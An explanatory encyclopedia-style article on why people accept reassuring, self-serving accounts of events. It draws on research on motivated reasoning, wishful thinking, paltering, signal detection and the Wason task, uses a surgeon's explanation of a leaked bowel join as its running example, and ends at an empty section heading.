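# How people come to accept reassuring accounts of events, and how well they detect motivated explanations

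## What are reassuring accounts and motivated explanations?

When something goes wrong, the person who explains it was often involved in it. For example, a manager may explain layoffs she ordered, or a doctor may explain a complication that followed his operation. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied whether hearers believe such explanations, whether they should, and how well they can pick out the ones that mainly suit the teller. Here, an *account* is a statement of what happened and why. A *reassuring account* is one that, if true, gives its hearer less to fear, regret or do. A *motivated explanation* is one shaped partly by what its teller gains if people believe it, whether or not the teller knows this.

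Suppose a surgeon removes a section of a man's bowel and joins the two ends. Four days later the join leaks, and the man spends three weeks in intensive care. The surgeon tells the man's wife that joins like this sometimes leak even after a perfect operation, that nobody missed anything, and that she could not have caught it sooner. She is relieved, because she had noticed that her husband felt hot the evening before and had not called a nurse. The account also suits the surgeon, who wants to avoid a lawsuit.

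Whether the surgeon's interest shaped her account, whether the wife wants to believe it, and whether it is true are separate questions. Answering one doesn't settle the others, so there are eight possible combinations of answers, all of them plausible. If the surgeon's interest shaped the account and the wife wants to believe it, the account may be false because the surgeon made the join badly and is covering for it. It may also be true, if the surgeon blamed bad luck to protect herself and never checked, but the join did leak through bad luck. A pathologist from another hospital, with nothing to gain, might give the wife the same account. She would still want to believe it, and he could be right or could have misread the tissue. The man's brother, who has disliked the hospital for years and hopes to hear of a blunder, would not welcome the surgeon's account, whether it was true or false.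 An insurance clerk with no feelings either way might read the pathologist's report, which could still be right or wrong.

Having a motive is also different from acting on it. The surgeon gains from the bad-luck story, but if she would have told it even without the threat of a lawsuit, the motive did not affect her explanation, so the explanation is not motivated.

Reassuring accounts from people who benefit from giving them are often true, at least in surgery. *Safety of inpatient care in surgical settings* (2024) reports a review of the records of 1,009 patients at 11 US hospitals. Trained nurses flagged admissions with possible adverse events, meaning harms caused by the care rather than the illness, and physicians reviewed these and confirmed 593 such events. They judged 123 definitely or probably preventable and another 230 possibly preventable. For the remaining 240, about two in five,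 a surgeon who said "nothing could have been done" would have been right in the reviewers' judgment, even if she benefited from saying it. An honest surgeon could judge the 230 possibly preventable events either way. These proportions can't be assumed to hold at other hospitals, because the share of adverse events that reviewers called preventable ranged from 7% to 93% across the studies covered in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*.

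People do not always want to hear an account that is reassuring in the sense defined above. Sattar, Johnson and Lawton (2020), in *The views and experiences of patients and health-care professionals*, pooled 15 interview and focus-group studies of how clinicians tell patients about such harms. Patients and relatives wanted detailed information, sincere regret and a promise that staff would work to prevent a repeat. One complained that the people involved were defensive and "were blaming the cancer".

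### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning in which a wish for a particular conclusion affects how someone seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. The psychologist Ziva Kunda used the term more broadly, for reasoning under any wish about its outcome. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Kunda argued that both kinds of goal influence which beliefs and rules of inference people use. People who want accuracy use the ones they consider most appropriate, and people who want a certain conclusion use the ones most likely to produce it.

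Experimenters create an accuracy goal by making errors matter more without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by warning people that they will have to justify their judgment to others. In a mock murder trial that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran in 1983, people who received this warning relied less on the evidence they saw first. The warning had no effect if it came after they had seen the evidence. Trying harder to be accurate does not always help. In a later study by Tetlock and Boettger, people who expected to justify their predictions were swayed more by irrelevant details than people who did not.

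The two goals can operate together. Kunda discusses a 1976 experiment in which people watched a taped conversation among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them, and liked them better than the other two. Kunda attributes the closer attention to the wish to know what the date was like, and the bias to the wish for a pleasant date. The woman listening to the surgeon is in a similar position. She wants to know what happened to her husband, and she wants it not to be her fault. Even if she listens closely, the second wish may still bias what she concludes.

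Kunda argues that people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". On this view, someone with a directional goal tries to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draws the desired conclusion only if they succeed. They search memory for support and find some, without noticing that they would have recalled different memories if they had wanted a different conclusion. In an experiment by Kunda, Sanitioso and Fong, extraverts and introverts both rated themselves as more extraverted after the experimenters led them to think extraversion was beneficial. The extraverts still rated themselves well above the introverts, so what people already knew about themselves limited how far their self-ratings shifted.

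The wife needs a reason that looks acceptable before she can believe that she has nothing to regret, and the surgeon's reassuring account gives her one.

Critics of this research argued in the 1970s that a self-serving conclusion may come from ordinary prior beliefs, with no wish involved. A surgeon whose last two hundred joins all held has decent grounds for thinking of bad luck first when one fails, and would do so even with no stake in the answer. Kunda held that prior beliefs can explain some of the experiments but not many others. They remain a possible explanation for any single account, though, so the fact that an account suits its teller does not establish that the teller's interest produced it.

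### Lies, sincere beliefs and selected truths

Lying is only one of several ways a motive can get into an account. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, a statement can be a lie even if it is true, as in the encyclopedia's example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his captors that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the captors arrest him there.

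Suppose the surgeon tested the join during the operation by pumping air into it, saw bubbles, and patched it when she could have remade it. If she tells the wife that the join tested sound, she is lying. But she may not intend to deceive anyone. She may recall that the patient smoked and that her other joins held, fail to think of the bubbles, and become convinced that this one failed by chance. That is *self-deception*, holding a false or ill-supported belief because one wants it to be true, and what she then tells the wife is sincere. Lying and self-deception are not sharply separated. Marsili notes in *Lying and Insincerity* that insincerity can vary in degree when speakers are uncertain, and a surgeon who half suspects the patch but says flatly that nobody missed anything is insincere to some degree.

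She can also mislead without saying anything she disbelieves. She can say, truthfully, that joins sometimes leak after a perfect operation, and add nothing more. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define *paltering* as actively using truthful statements to give a misleading impression. They distinguish it from passively leaving out relevant information and from actively stating falsehoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him last night. Some philosophers would count this as a lie too, since Mary means to deceive. Distinguishing paltering from stating falsehoods is still useful, because John could verify every word Mary said and still reach the wrong conclusion.

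In the studies that Sattar and colleagues reviewed, doctors and nurses generally favoured telling patients about harm, but some described leaving facts out, putting the event in the best light they could, or explaining it in clinical terms that made it hard for a family to connect the error with the injury. Their reasons included fear of litigation and blame, and also a wish to be kind. One clinician said of errors caught before they reached the patient, "My job is to relieve anxiety, not to create it." Either motive can lead a clinician to give the same account, so a listener can't tell from the account alone which one was behind it.

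*Rationalization*, by contrast, means giving reasons for a belief or an act other than the ones that produced it. If the surgeon patched the join because she was running late and now cites research in favour of patching, she is rationalizing, even if the research is excellent.

Which checks can work depends on these differences. A hearer who asks only whether the surgeon believes what she says may catch a lie but will miss a sincere mistake. Comparing each sentence with the hospital record will catch both, but it will miss paltering, which misleads with true statements.

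### Two errors, and why suspicion is not skill

A hearer can go wrong by accepting false reassurance or by rejecting true reassurance. Accepting a false account means failing to act on a real problem. Kunda gives the example of people who play down the early symptoms of skin cancer. The harm from rejecting a true account is harder to notice. The wife who refuses to believe the surgeon may feel regret she has no cause for, or spend years on a lawsuit over an accident that nobody could have prevented.

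Anyone can avoid the first error without skill by believing nothing. Signal detection theory, a framework for judgments from noisy evidence, addresses this problem by separating discriminability, how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart, from response bias, how ready the judge is to give one answer over the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the need for this separation with a memory test. Someone studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and has to say whether each is familiar. A person with no memory at all could get a perfect score by answering "yes" every time, so the test must mix in new faces to detect this.

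The same holds for accounts. In the invented counts below, three judges each hear 100 false reassuring accounts and 100 true ones.

| Judge | False accounts rejected | False accounts accepted | True accounts accepted | True accounts rejected | Ability ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50 | 50 | 84 | 16 | 1 |
| Suspicious | 84 | 16 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Discerning | 84 | 16 | 84 | 16 | 2 |

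The last column is the usual measure of ability,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of false accounts that the judge rejects, $F$ is the share of true accounts that the judge rejects, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that $z(0.84)$ is about 1, $z(0.50)$ is 0 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. (This assumes that the judge's impressions of true and of false accounts each follow a bell curve, with equal spread.) The trusting judge scores 0 − (−1) = 1 and the suspicious judge 1 − 0 = 1. They are equally good at telling the accounts apart and differ only in how much doubt it takes before they reject one.

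In an experiment that used only false accounts, the suspicious judge would score the same as the discerning one, 84 out of 100. Counting correct answers across true and false accounts doesn't reliably fix this, because the total depends on how many accounts are false. The trusting and suspicious judges both get 134 of 200 right only because half the accounts are false. If one in ten were false, the trusting judge would be right about 81% of the time and the suspicious judge about 53%, though neither judge's ability would have changed. In the encyclopedia's own example, two people with the same $d'$ of 2 score 84% and 74%.

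Becoming more suspicious does not by itself make a person better at telling true accounts from false ones, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. How much doubt should lead someone to reject an account depends on how common false accounts are and how much harm would come from accepting a false one or rejecting a true one. A patient deciding whether to let the same surgeon operate again may reasonably ask for more assurance than one who only wants to understand what happened.

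### Three tasks under one word

Researchers and ordinary speakers both talk of "seeing through" a self-serving explanation, and the phrase covers at least three different tasks.

*Motive discounting* is believing a statement less because one knows the speaker gains from it. The wife discounts the surgeon's account if she believes it less after a nurse mentions that the surgeon is already facing two lawsuits. She can do this without noticing anything about the account itself, and the news would lower her confidence in a true account as readily as in a false one.

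*Motive detection* means inferring from an account and its setting that a motive shaped the account. Here nobody mentions the lawsuits, so the wife has to notice for herself that the surgeon talked at length about leaks in general but never described this operation, and infer why. Even if she identifies the motive correctly, she could be wrong to conclude that the account is false, because motivated explanations are sometimes true.

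*Accuracy discrimination* is distinguishing true accounts from false ones when the people giving them have the same motive. If ten surgeons who all fear lawsuits blame bad luck, and five of them are right, knowing their motive doesn't help a hearer identify the five, because all ten share it. A hearer could be good at detecting motives and discount motivated accounts sensibly, and still do no better than chance.

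To tell which of the ten accounts are true, a hearer needs evidence that is more likely to appear with a true account than a false one, or the reverse. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of that evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

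Hearers can easily consider how well an account fits the facts without considering how well the alternative fits them. *Fit* is how probable the known facts would be if an account were true. The surgeon's account fits well, because a leak caused by bad luck would bring on a fever, and the man had one. But a leak from a badly made join would bring one on too, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the fever doesn't help his wife decide between the accounts. A record of the bubbles would help her, if there is one.

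## Do people believe what comforts them?

The wife may believe the surgeon's account because it comforts her, but she may also believe it because she trusts surgeons in general or has read that joins in the bowel often leak. To find out whether comfort affects belief, a researcher has to vary how comforting a conclusion is while keeping the evidence for it the same. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues did this in five experiments with 1,714 participants, reported in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024).

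### Mistaking danger for safety

In the first experiment, the researchers connected one wrist of each of the 60 participants to a device that gave electric shocks, set to a strength the person had rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. On each trial, a striped patch leaning left or right appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds. Participants said which way it leaned and how confident they were, and could win up to €20 for accurate answers. They knew that if the patch leaned in the direction designated as dangerous, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock in the next few seconds, whatever they answered. They therefore had a financial incentive to report what they saw, and could not prevent a shock by answering differently.

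Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking by subtracting accuracy on dangerous patterns from accuracy on safe ones. Participants got 72.3% of the safe patterns right and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. A general tendency to see leftward leans could not produce this gap, because the dangerous direction was sometimes left and sometimes right. The other four experiments ran online and used money instead of shocks. A negative gap in the table means that people did better on the unwelcome pattern.

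| Experiment | People | What they judged | Unwelcome outcome | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Lean of one patch | Electric shock | 4 |
| 2 | 221 | Lean of one patch | Losing 10p or £5 | 17 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall lean of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether 100 dots were mostly red or blue | Losing £1 | 8 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Lean of one patch | Losing 50p | 14 |
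| 5, gains | 300 | Lean of one patch | Not gaining 50p | −5 |

Across the first four experiments, people averaged 78.1% accuracy on safe patterns and 69.8% on dangerous ones. Guessing would score 50%, so the threat cut their advantage over guessing by nearly a third. The gap varied a good deal between experiments, and Engelmann and colleagues warn against using its size to predict effects elsewhere.

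Participants did about as well when nothing threatened them as they did on average when something might, so fear does not seem to have simply made them worse at the task. The two figures were almost identical in experiment 4 and differed by 2.7 points in experiment 2. A mistaken belief that answering "safe" would protect them also doesn't seem to explain the gap. It was 8.3 points among the 81% who understood that their answers had no effect on their losses, not reliably different from the 9.7 points among everyone else.

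Ambiguity made the effect stronger in all four experiments. With shocks, the gap was about 2 points for the easy patterns and about 8 for the hardest. Paying more for accuracy mostly made no difference, even when the prize rose from 5p to £10. People took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder when the prize was larger, but in experiment 2, for example, the gap was 16.6 points with a 10p prize and 17.0 with an £8 prize. Higher pay reduced the gap only in experiment 4, where people could count the dots, and only among some of those who counted.

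These results are awkward for a common idea in economics, that people trade the comfort of a false belief against its cost. Engelmann and colleagues turned the idea into a model, in which the amount of wishful thinking, $W$, is

$$W = \frac{2\sigma q Z}{M + 2\lambda(s)}$$

$\sigma$ is how much dread matters to the person, $q$ is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, $Z$ is how bad the shock is, and $M$ is the prize for accuracy. $\lambda(s)$ is how hard it is to believe something other than what one saw, which rises with $s$, the clarity of the pattern. The model therefore predicts less wishful thinking when the pattern is clearer or the prize is bigger, and more when the threat is worse. Only the prediction about clarity held up throughout. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious, but it widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could easily be due to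 chance. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can distort a belief without difficulty up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, and not at all beyond it. If the same is true of accounts of accidents, having a lot to lose from a false account would not by itself protect the wife from believing it.

Experiment 5 compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost 50p each time a certain pattern appeared, while the other gained 50p each time. Both groups could expect to finish with £8, but only the first showed wishful thinking. People in the second group were slightly better at spotting the patterns that brought them nothing, the opposite of wishful thinking. They may have been hedging, because someone who correctly answers "no gain" still has a chance of the accuracy prize. Consistent with this, the effect was small and not statistically significant among people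 who described themselves as risk-seeking.

So dread seems to matter more than hope here. That makes the finding relevant to reassuring accounts, which often give the hearer less to fear. But these participants were judging what they had seen themselves, and accepting another person's statement may work differently.

### Do people learn more from good news?

In 2011, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and two colleagues published a study of how people revise estimates of their own risks when given new information. Garrett and Sharot (2017) describe the task in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. People estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery. They are then told how often each one happens to people like them, and estimate their own chances again. An average of 30% is good news for someone who guessed 40% and bad news for someone who guessed 20%. Sharot's group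 found that people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad.

In 2016, Punit Shah and colleagues argued that someone with no wish to be optimistic could produce the same pattern. Part of their argument is about how the researchers sort news into good and bad. Suppose a man thinks that people like him have a 40% chance of being robbed, but that his own chance is only 10%, because he rarely goes out. He then reads that the average is 30%. The researchers count this as bad news because 30% is higher than his own 10%, but for him it is good news because the average is lower than he thought.

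We can calculate the right response using odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. He put his own odds at 1 to 9 and the average odds at 2 to 3, so he took his odds to be a sixth of the average. The true average odds are 3 to 7, and a sixth of that is 1 to 14, so he should lower his estimate from 10% to about 7%. In the data, he then appears to have received bad news and changed his estimate in the wrong direction.

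Shah and colleagues also simulated people who reason perfectly from the evidence, and found an "optimistic" bias in them too. When the researchers asked real participants about pleasant events, the bias reversed, and people learned more from bad news. A general wish to be optimistic would not produce that reversal.

Garrett and Sharot replied to all three points. Two earlier studies had asked participants to estimate the average, sorted the news accordingly, and still found the bias. They said the simulation assumed that nearly everyone's personal evidence put them at lower risk than average, whereas the evidence in their own data did not clearly indicate higher or lower risk. They also attributed the reversal for pleasant events to the choice of events, most of which were uncommon. If the true rate is 10%, someone who guesses 60% can lower their estimate by 50 points, while someone who guesses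 5% can raise theirs by only 5. Large corrections are therefore mostly downward, which is good news for misfortunes but bad news for pleasant events. When Garrett and Sharot simulated 1,000 experiments with random guesses and these events' rates, all showed the reversal.

The researchers then ran a new experiment on everyday events over the coming month, using rates that averaged about 50%. For unpleasant events, the 142 participants moved their estimates by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 points after bad news. For pleasant events, the difference was smaller, at 8.7 points after good news and 7.8 after bad news. The result may not apply to people with depression, because the researchers excluded anyone whose answers suggested it.

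Sharot had a stake in this dispute, so tests by others are useful. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compared how much people learned from new information with how much perfect reasoners would have learned from it. People learned slightly more from good news, whereas perfect reasoners would have learned slightly more from bad news. This is evidence against Shah's explanation, though it comes from only 27 people. However, Burton and colleagues reported in 2022 that the asymmetry also appears for neutral events, where there is nothing to be optimistic about. If so, the method may create the asymmetry. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failed attempt to replicate their result.

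The dispute is hard to settle with this task because the researchers never vary what people want to be true. They have to reconstruct what each participant believed beforehand and how an honest reasoner with those beliefs would have responded. Small mistakes in the reconstruction matter when the effect is only a few points. Even Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias*, found that prior beliefs could account for the asymmetry when people estimated the population's risk rather than their own.

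### Ruling out honest disagreement

Prior beliefs also make most research on motivated reasoning hard to interpret. People often already believe what they would like to be true, and it is reasonable to trust a source more when it agrees with what one has good grounds to believe. Suppose two people hear that crime has fallen, from a source that is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. One was already 80% sure that crime had fallen, so she should now think it 80% likely that the source is always right. The other was 20% sure, so he should think it 20% likely. Their estimates differ by 60 points, though both have reasoned correctly. If she supports the government and he opposes it, an observer could easily mistake this difference for motivated reasoning.

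The economist Michael Thaler found a way to remove the problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). In one question, participants learn the US murder rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and guess the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Thaler pays them to give their median guess, the number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose a woman guesses 50 per million. She then reads that the answer is greater than 50, or that it is less. The message comes from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. She doesn't know which, and Thaler pays her for accurately judging how likely the source is to be True News.

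Suppose a participant thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below 50. She should then expect both True News and Fake News to say "greater" half the time. She can't learn anything about the source from the message, so if she reasons without bias, she will trust "greater" and "less" equally. If Republicans trust "greater" more because it makes a Democratic president look bad, and Democrats trust "less" more, their different beliefs about crime can't explain the gap, because each person's message is relative to their own guess.

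In Thaler's notation, $T$ and $F$ are the true and fake sources, $x$ is the message, and a person judges the source by

$$\log\frac{P(T\mid x)}{P(F\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(T)}{P(F)} + \log\frac{P(x\mid T)}{P(x\mid F)} + \varphi\,[m(T,x)-m(F,x)]$$

The first term on the right is how much the person trusted the source before the message, and the second is the log of the likelihood ratio. Anyone following the rules of probability would use only these two terms. The last term is the effect of wishful thinking, where $m$ is how attractive a conclusion is and $\varphi$ is how much this affects the person's judgment. Using the median makes the likelihood ratio 1, so its log is 0. If people still trust one message more than the other, the last term is the likely reason.

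Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018, using nine politically charged questions on topics including climate change, gun laws and refugees. The main analysis covered 897 people who preferred one party. They rated messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not, with a margin of error of a little over one point. The effect appeared on eight of the nine questions and was larger among strong partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, was higher than for unwelcome political messages but lower than for welcome ones. People also put more trust in messages saying they had done better than others in the experiment. A replication a year later confirmed the main results.

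On the political questions, people trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. Their first guesses tended to be wrong in the direction they favoured, and because Fake News messages were always false, they placed the answer even further in that direction.

Some participants may not have understood what a median is, but the result was much the same among those whose answers showed no sign of a lopsided range of guesses. Others may have been cheering for their party instead of reporting what they thought. That would make their first guess partisan but give them no reason to become more partisan afterwards. Yet among the half of participants who gave a second guess, guesses moved more after messages that suited their party. Thaler could not fully rule out the possibility that some people guessed hastily at first and drifted towards their party's view once they thought about it, but participants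 spent about as long on the unwelcome messages as on the welcome ones.

The political messages gave people a side to defend as well as something pleasant to believe. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, therefore used the same design with news that was mainly good or bad rather than political. The questions covered, for example, the five-year survival rate for children with a certain leukemia, how many infants die, and how happy other people say they are. In 5,692 judgments, 1,521 participants rated good news 57.5% likely to be true and bad news 57.8%.

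The same study did detect other biases, which suggests that this null result was not due to a weak experiment. Participants trusted messages that favoured their party 5.3 points more than messages that did not, and messages that flattered their own performance 8.5 points more than unflattering ones. The data rule out an effect of good news even a third as large as these. People whose first guesses were too hopeful trusted good news no more than people whose guesses were too gloomy, so optimists and pessimists were not cancelling each other out. In a separate survey, most people expected the good news to make others happier but did not expect it to bias what others believed.

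### Taking comfort from authorities

People may also find it comforting to believe that someone competent is in charge. Consistent with this, Engelmann and colleagues cite studies showing that religious belief is stronger in populations that face earthquakes, and that politicians who promise easy fixes get more support where economic prospects are poor. But a voter in a declining town has a reason to try a new party whether or not its promises are comforting.

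The psychologists Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay proposed in 2012 that people who feel unable to understand a public issue trust the government more to deal with it, and avoid learning about the issue so that they can keep that trust. Their proposal draws on system justification theory, the theory that people are motivated to see their society as fair and legitimate, partly because believing otherwise is distressing.

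People could arrive at this trust through ordinary reasoning. Someone who can't follow monetary policy has good reason to leave it to people who can, just as the wife had good reason to leave the operation to the surgeon. Avoiding information is better evidence of a motive than trust is, but people may also avoid a subject because they expect not to understand it. The evidence for a motive would be stronger if they avoided reports that might show the government failing but read equally difficult reports that made it look good.

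The claim about distress has a similar weakness. If people who think their society is fair are also calmer, the belief may be calming them, or society may treat them well, which would give them good reason both to be calm and to think it fair. Comparing people in similar circumstances would help distinguish these explanations. So would following the same people over time to see whether their distress falls after they come to think society is fairer.

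### How far comfort goes

The evidence that people believe what comforts them is strongest when the facts are ambiguous and a conclusion removes a threat to the person judging it, or when the conclusion flatters that person or their political side. The effects are usually moderate. A 9-point gap in trust will tip close decisions, but other factors determine most of a person's judgment. People also differ. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, most participants showed some wishful thinking but some showed the opposite, and a person's score on half of the trials predicted their score on the other half fairly well.

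The good-news effect on people's estimates of their own future risks is a few points in size and still disputed. The evidence is even weaker when the good news is the prospect of winning money. Engelmann and colleagues describe one experiment that found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and another that found no difference in how people learned from good and bad news about winning prizes. A 2007 meta-analysis they cite found that people's wishes affected which outcome they predicted, but not how probable they said it was.

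Thaler found no effect for good news about strangers. He concludes that people don't adopt a belief just because it is pleasant, and that it must also serve them in some other way, such as by protecting their self-image or helping them persuade others. The shock experiments don't fit neatly with that conclusion, because seeing a patch as leaning left does neither. But those experiments threatened the participants themselves, while Thaler's questions about leukemia and infant deaths mostly did not. A 150-millisecond flash is also much easier to misperceive than a printed message that reads "greater than."

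A stranger reading about the wife's case might be glad to hear that such leaks can follow a perfect operation, but these experiments give little reason to think he would believe it because of that. The wife has more at stake when she is told that she could not have caught the leak sooner, because that concerns her own conduct.

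## Why does a comforting account come to seem well supported?

If Kunda is right, the wife needs acceptable reasons before she can believe the surgeon's account. Wanting it to be true can help her find them by affecting which questions she asks, when she stops asking, how much proof she demands, how she interprets unclear facts and what she remembers.

### Which questions people ask

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a task that shows whether people look for evidence that could prove a claim wrong. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The claim is that any card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Participants must turn over only the cards needed to check it.

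The right answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would disprove the claim, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 or the K can't disprove it, because the claim allows any letter behind an even number and any number behind a consonant. In a typical study, about one person in five gets this right. The most common mistakes are adding the 4 and leaving out the 7. Wason thought people were looking for cards that could confirm the claim. Offering money for the right answer does little to help.

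Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), tested whether people do better on the task when they want the claim they are testing to be false. They gave 44 students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, designed to give nearly everyone a clearly high or clearly low score. The students then read that scientists were studying a group of monks and rabbis. About half read that the scientists wanted to know whether everyone with low scores had died early, and the rest read the same about high scores. Each of four cards described one of the men, with the labels "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", and the students chose two to turn over.

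The claim threatened students whose own score matched it. Of these, 11 of 24 chose correctly, compared with 2 of the 20 students it did not threaten. Most people in both groups turned over the card with the score named in the claim. The difference came from the "late death" card, which people usually overlook.

In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers", and could turn over as many cards as they liked. Among those testing an insulting claim about their own group, 52% chose correctly, compared with 16% when the insult was about another group and 14% when the claim flattered their own. Familiarity with the stereotype doesn't explain the result, because people also know the flattering stereotypes about their group. But a woman who drives well knows that the claim about women drivers is false, and thinking of herself may help her choose the right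 card. Her success would then come partly from knowledge, not from wanting the claim to be false. The first experiment is harder to explain this way, because few students know how long emotional monks live, but that experiment was small.

Suppose the surgeon tells the family that a nurse called a doctor whenever the patient had a fever. The wife, hoping this is true, might look up the nights when a nurse called and feel reassured to find fevers. The brother, hoping it is false, is more likely to check the temperatures on nights when nobody called. Only his check could reveal a missed fever, though his motive is no better than hers.

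### When they stop looking

In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published three experiments on how much information people want before they reach a conclusion. In one, people judged a student's intelligence from a series of mostly unflattering cards and could stop when they had made up their minds. Those who liked the student kept going. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted on the research blog Decision Science News, says that those who disliked him stopped after a few cards.

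In the other two studies, participants put saliva on a strip of paper that they thought would test them for an enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that the strip would turn green if they were healthy, and others that it would turn green if they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the first group got bad news and the second got good news. People who got bad news took longer to decide that the test had finished and were more likely to repeat it. They also rated the test as less accurate, and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

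People can be misled if they stop looking once they hear an answer they like, even if every answer they hear is honest. Suppose half of all doctors would blame a leak on bad luck, whatever had really happened, so that their opinions are no evidence of the cause. If the wife keeps asking doctors until she likes the answer, she has a seven in eight chance of hearing a reassuring one from the first three. This would do no harm if she gave the doctors who disagreed the same weight, but she may treat the welcome answer as settling the matter.

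### How much proof they demand

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich proposed in 1991 that people in effect ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they want to be true and "Must I believe this?" about claims they don't. They can usually accept a welcome claim because almost any claim has some evidence for it, and they can often reject an unwelcome one because almost any evidence has a flaw.

Either standard can be reasonable. Dawson and colleagues point out that American courts use both, requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction but only a likelihood above one half in a civil case. But a person who chooses between them based on what they want to believe can end up believing it while thinking they only followed the evidence. Even under the stricter standard, Dawson and colleagues report, people who want to reject a claim usually accept it if they examine the evidence closely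 and it turns out to be strong.

People can also have good reasons to examine bad news more closely. Suppose 5% of people have an enzyme deficiency, and a test for it gives the wrong result 10% of the time. Someone who gets a bad result then has only a 32% chance of having the deficiency, while someone who gets a good result has a better than 99% chance of not having it. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test only after a bad result. Ditto and Lopez's participants probably expected to be healthy, so some of their doubts about bad news may have been reasonable. In an experiment by Edwards and Smith (1996), people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs and tried harder to refute them, which may also have been partly reasonable. That experiment shows the effect of disbelieving a claim, which may differ from the effect of wishing it were false.

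In the doctoral dissertation *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) tries to show that prior beliefs are not the whole explanation. In four studies, people were sceptical of good evidence against the view they preferred, and were also willing to count weak information in its favour as evidence, including anecdotes and the opinion of a single person with no expertise. If a neighbour says that her own uncle's join leaked at a famous hospital and nobody was to blame, the wife may take this as support for the surgeon, but if the neighbour says that the uncle's surgeon was careless, the wife may reply that one case proves nothing.

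A strong prior belief is a good reason to look for flaws in a study that contradicts it, but a weaker reason to count an anecdote that agrees with it as evidence. In two further experiments, Jettinghoff gave people a moral motive and found that they selectively treated anecdotes as evidence, even if they said they valued being unbiased.

### How they read unclear facts, and what they remember

Evidence often needs interpretation, and people's existing views can affect how they judge it. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the results so that each method supported deterrence for some readers and not for others. Both groups found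 the study that agreed with them more convincing, whichever method it used. Both methods have real weaknesses, so readers could find fault with whichever study they disagreed with.

Vague words also leave room for a comforting interpretation. In a 1989 study, David Dunning and two colleagues found that students rated themselves above their peers mainly on traits that could mean many things. Writing down their own criteria first made no difference, and their ratings fell only when they had to use criteria that someone else had written. The surgeon's statement that "nobody missed anything" may be true if missing something means ignoring an alarm, but false if it includes failing to notice a temperature that rose slowly over two days. The wife could settle on the first meaning without noticing that she had chosen it. Writing down what she means would not necessarily help, but asking the pathologist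 what staff should have noticed might.

People then find more support for the comforting account in their memories. In experiments related to the one on extraversion described earlier, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong asked people to recall examples of their own behaviour. Those who had been led to see extraversion as an advantage thought of outgoing behaviour first and recalled it faster. Ryan Carlson and colleagues found in 2020 that people who had shared less money with a stranger than they considered fair tended to remember sharing more than they had. The surgeon's memory of the operation could also become more reassuring, as could the wife's memory of how hot her husband had felt.

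Some distortions of memory can work against a comforting account. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely they thought various outcomes were. Afterwards, people remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower chances to those they believed had not. Three to six months later, 84% of them showed this *hindsight bias*. The bias may make a leak seem easy to foresee, which could lead the wife to blame herself and make it harder for her to believe the surgeon's claim that nobody could have known.

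### When an explanation feels right

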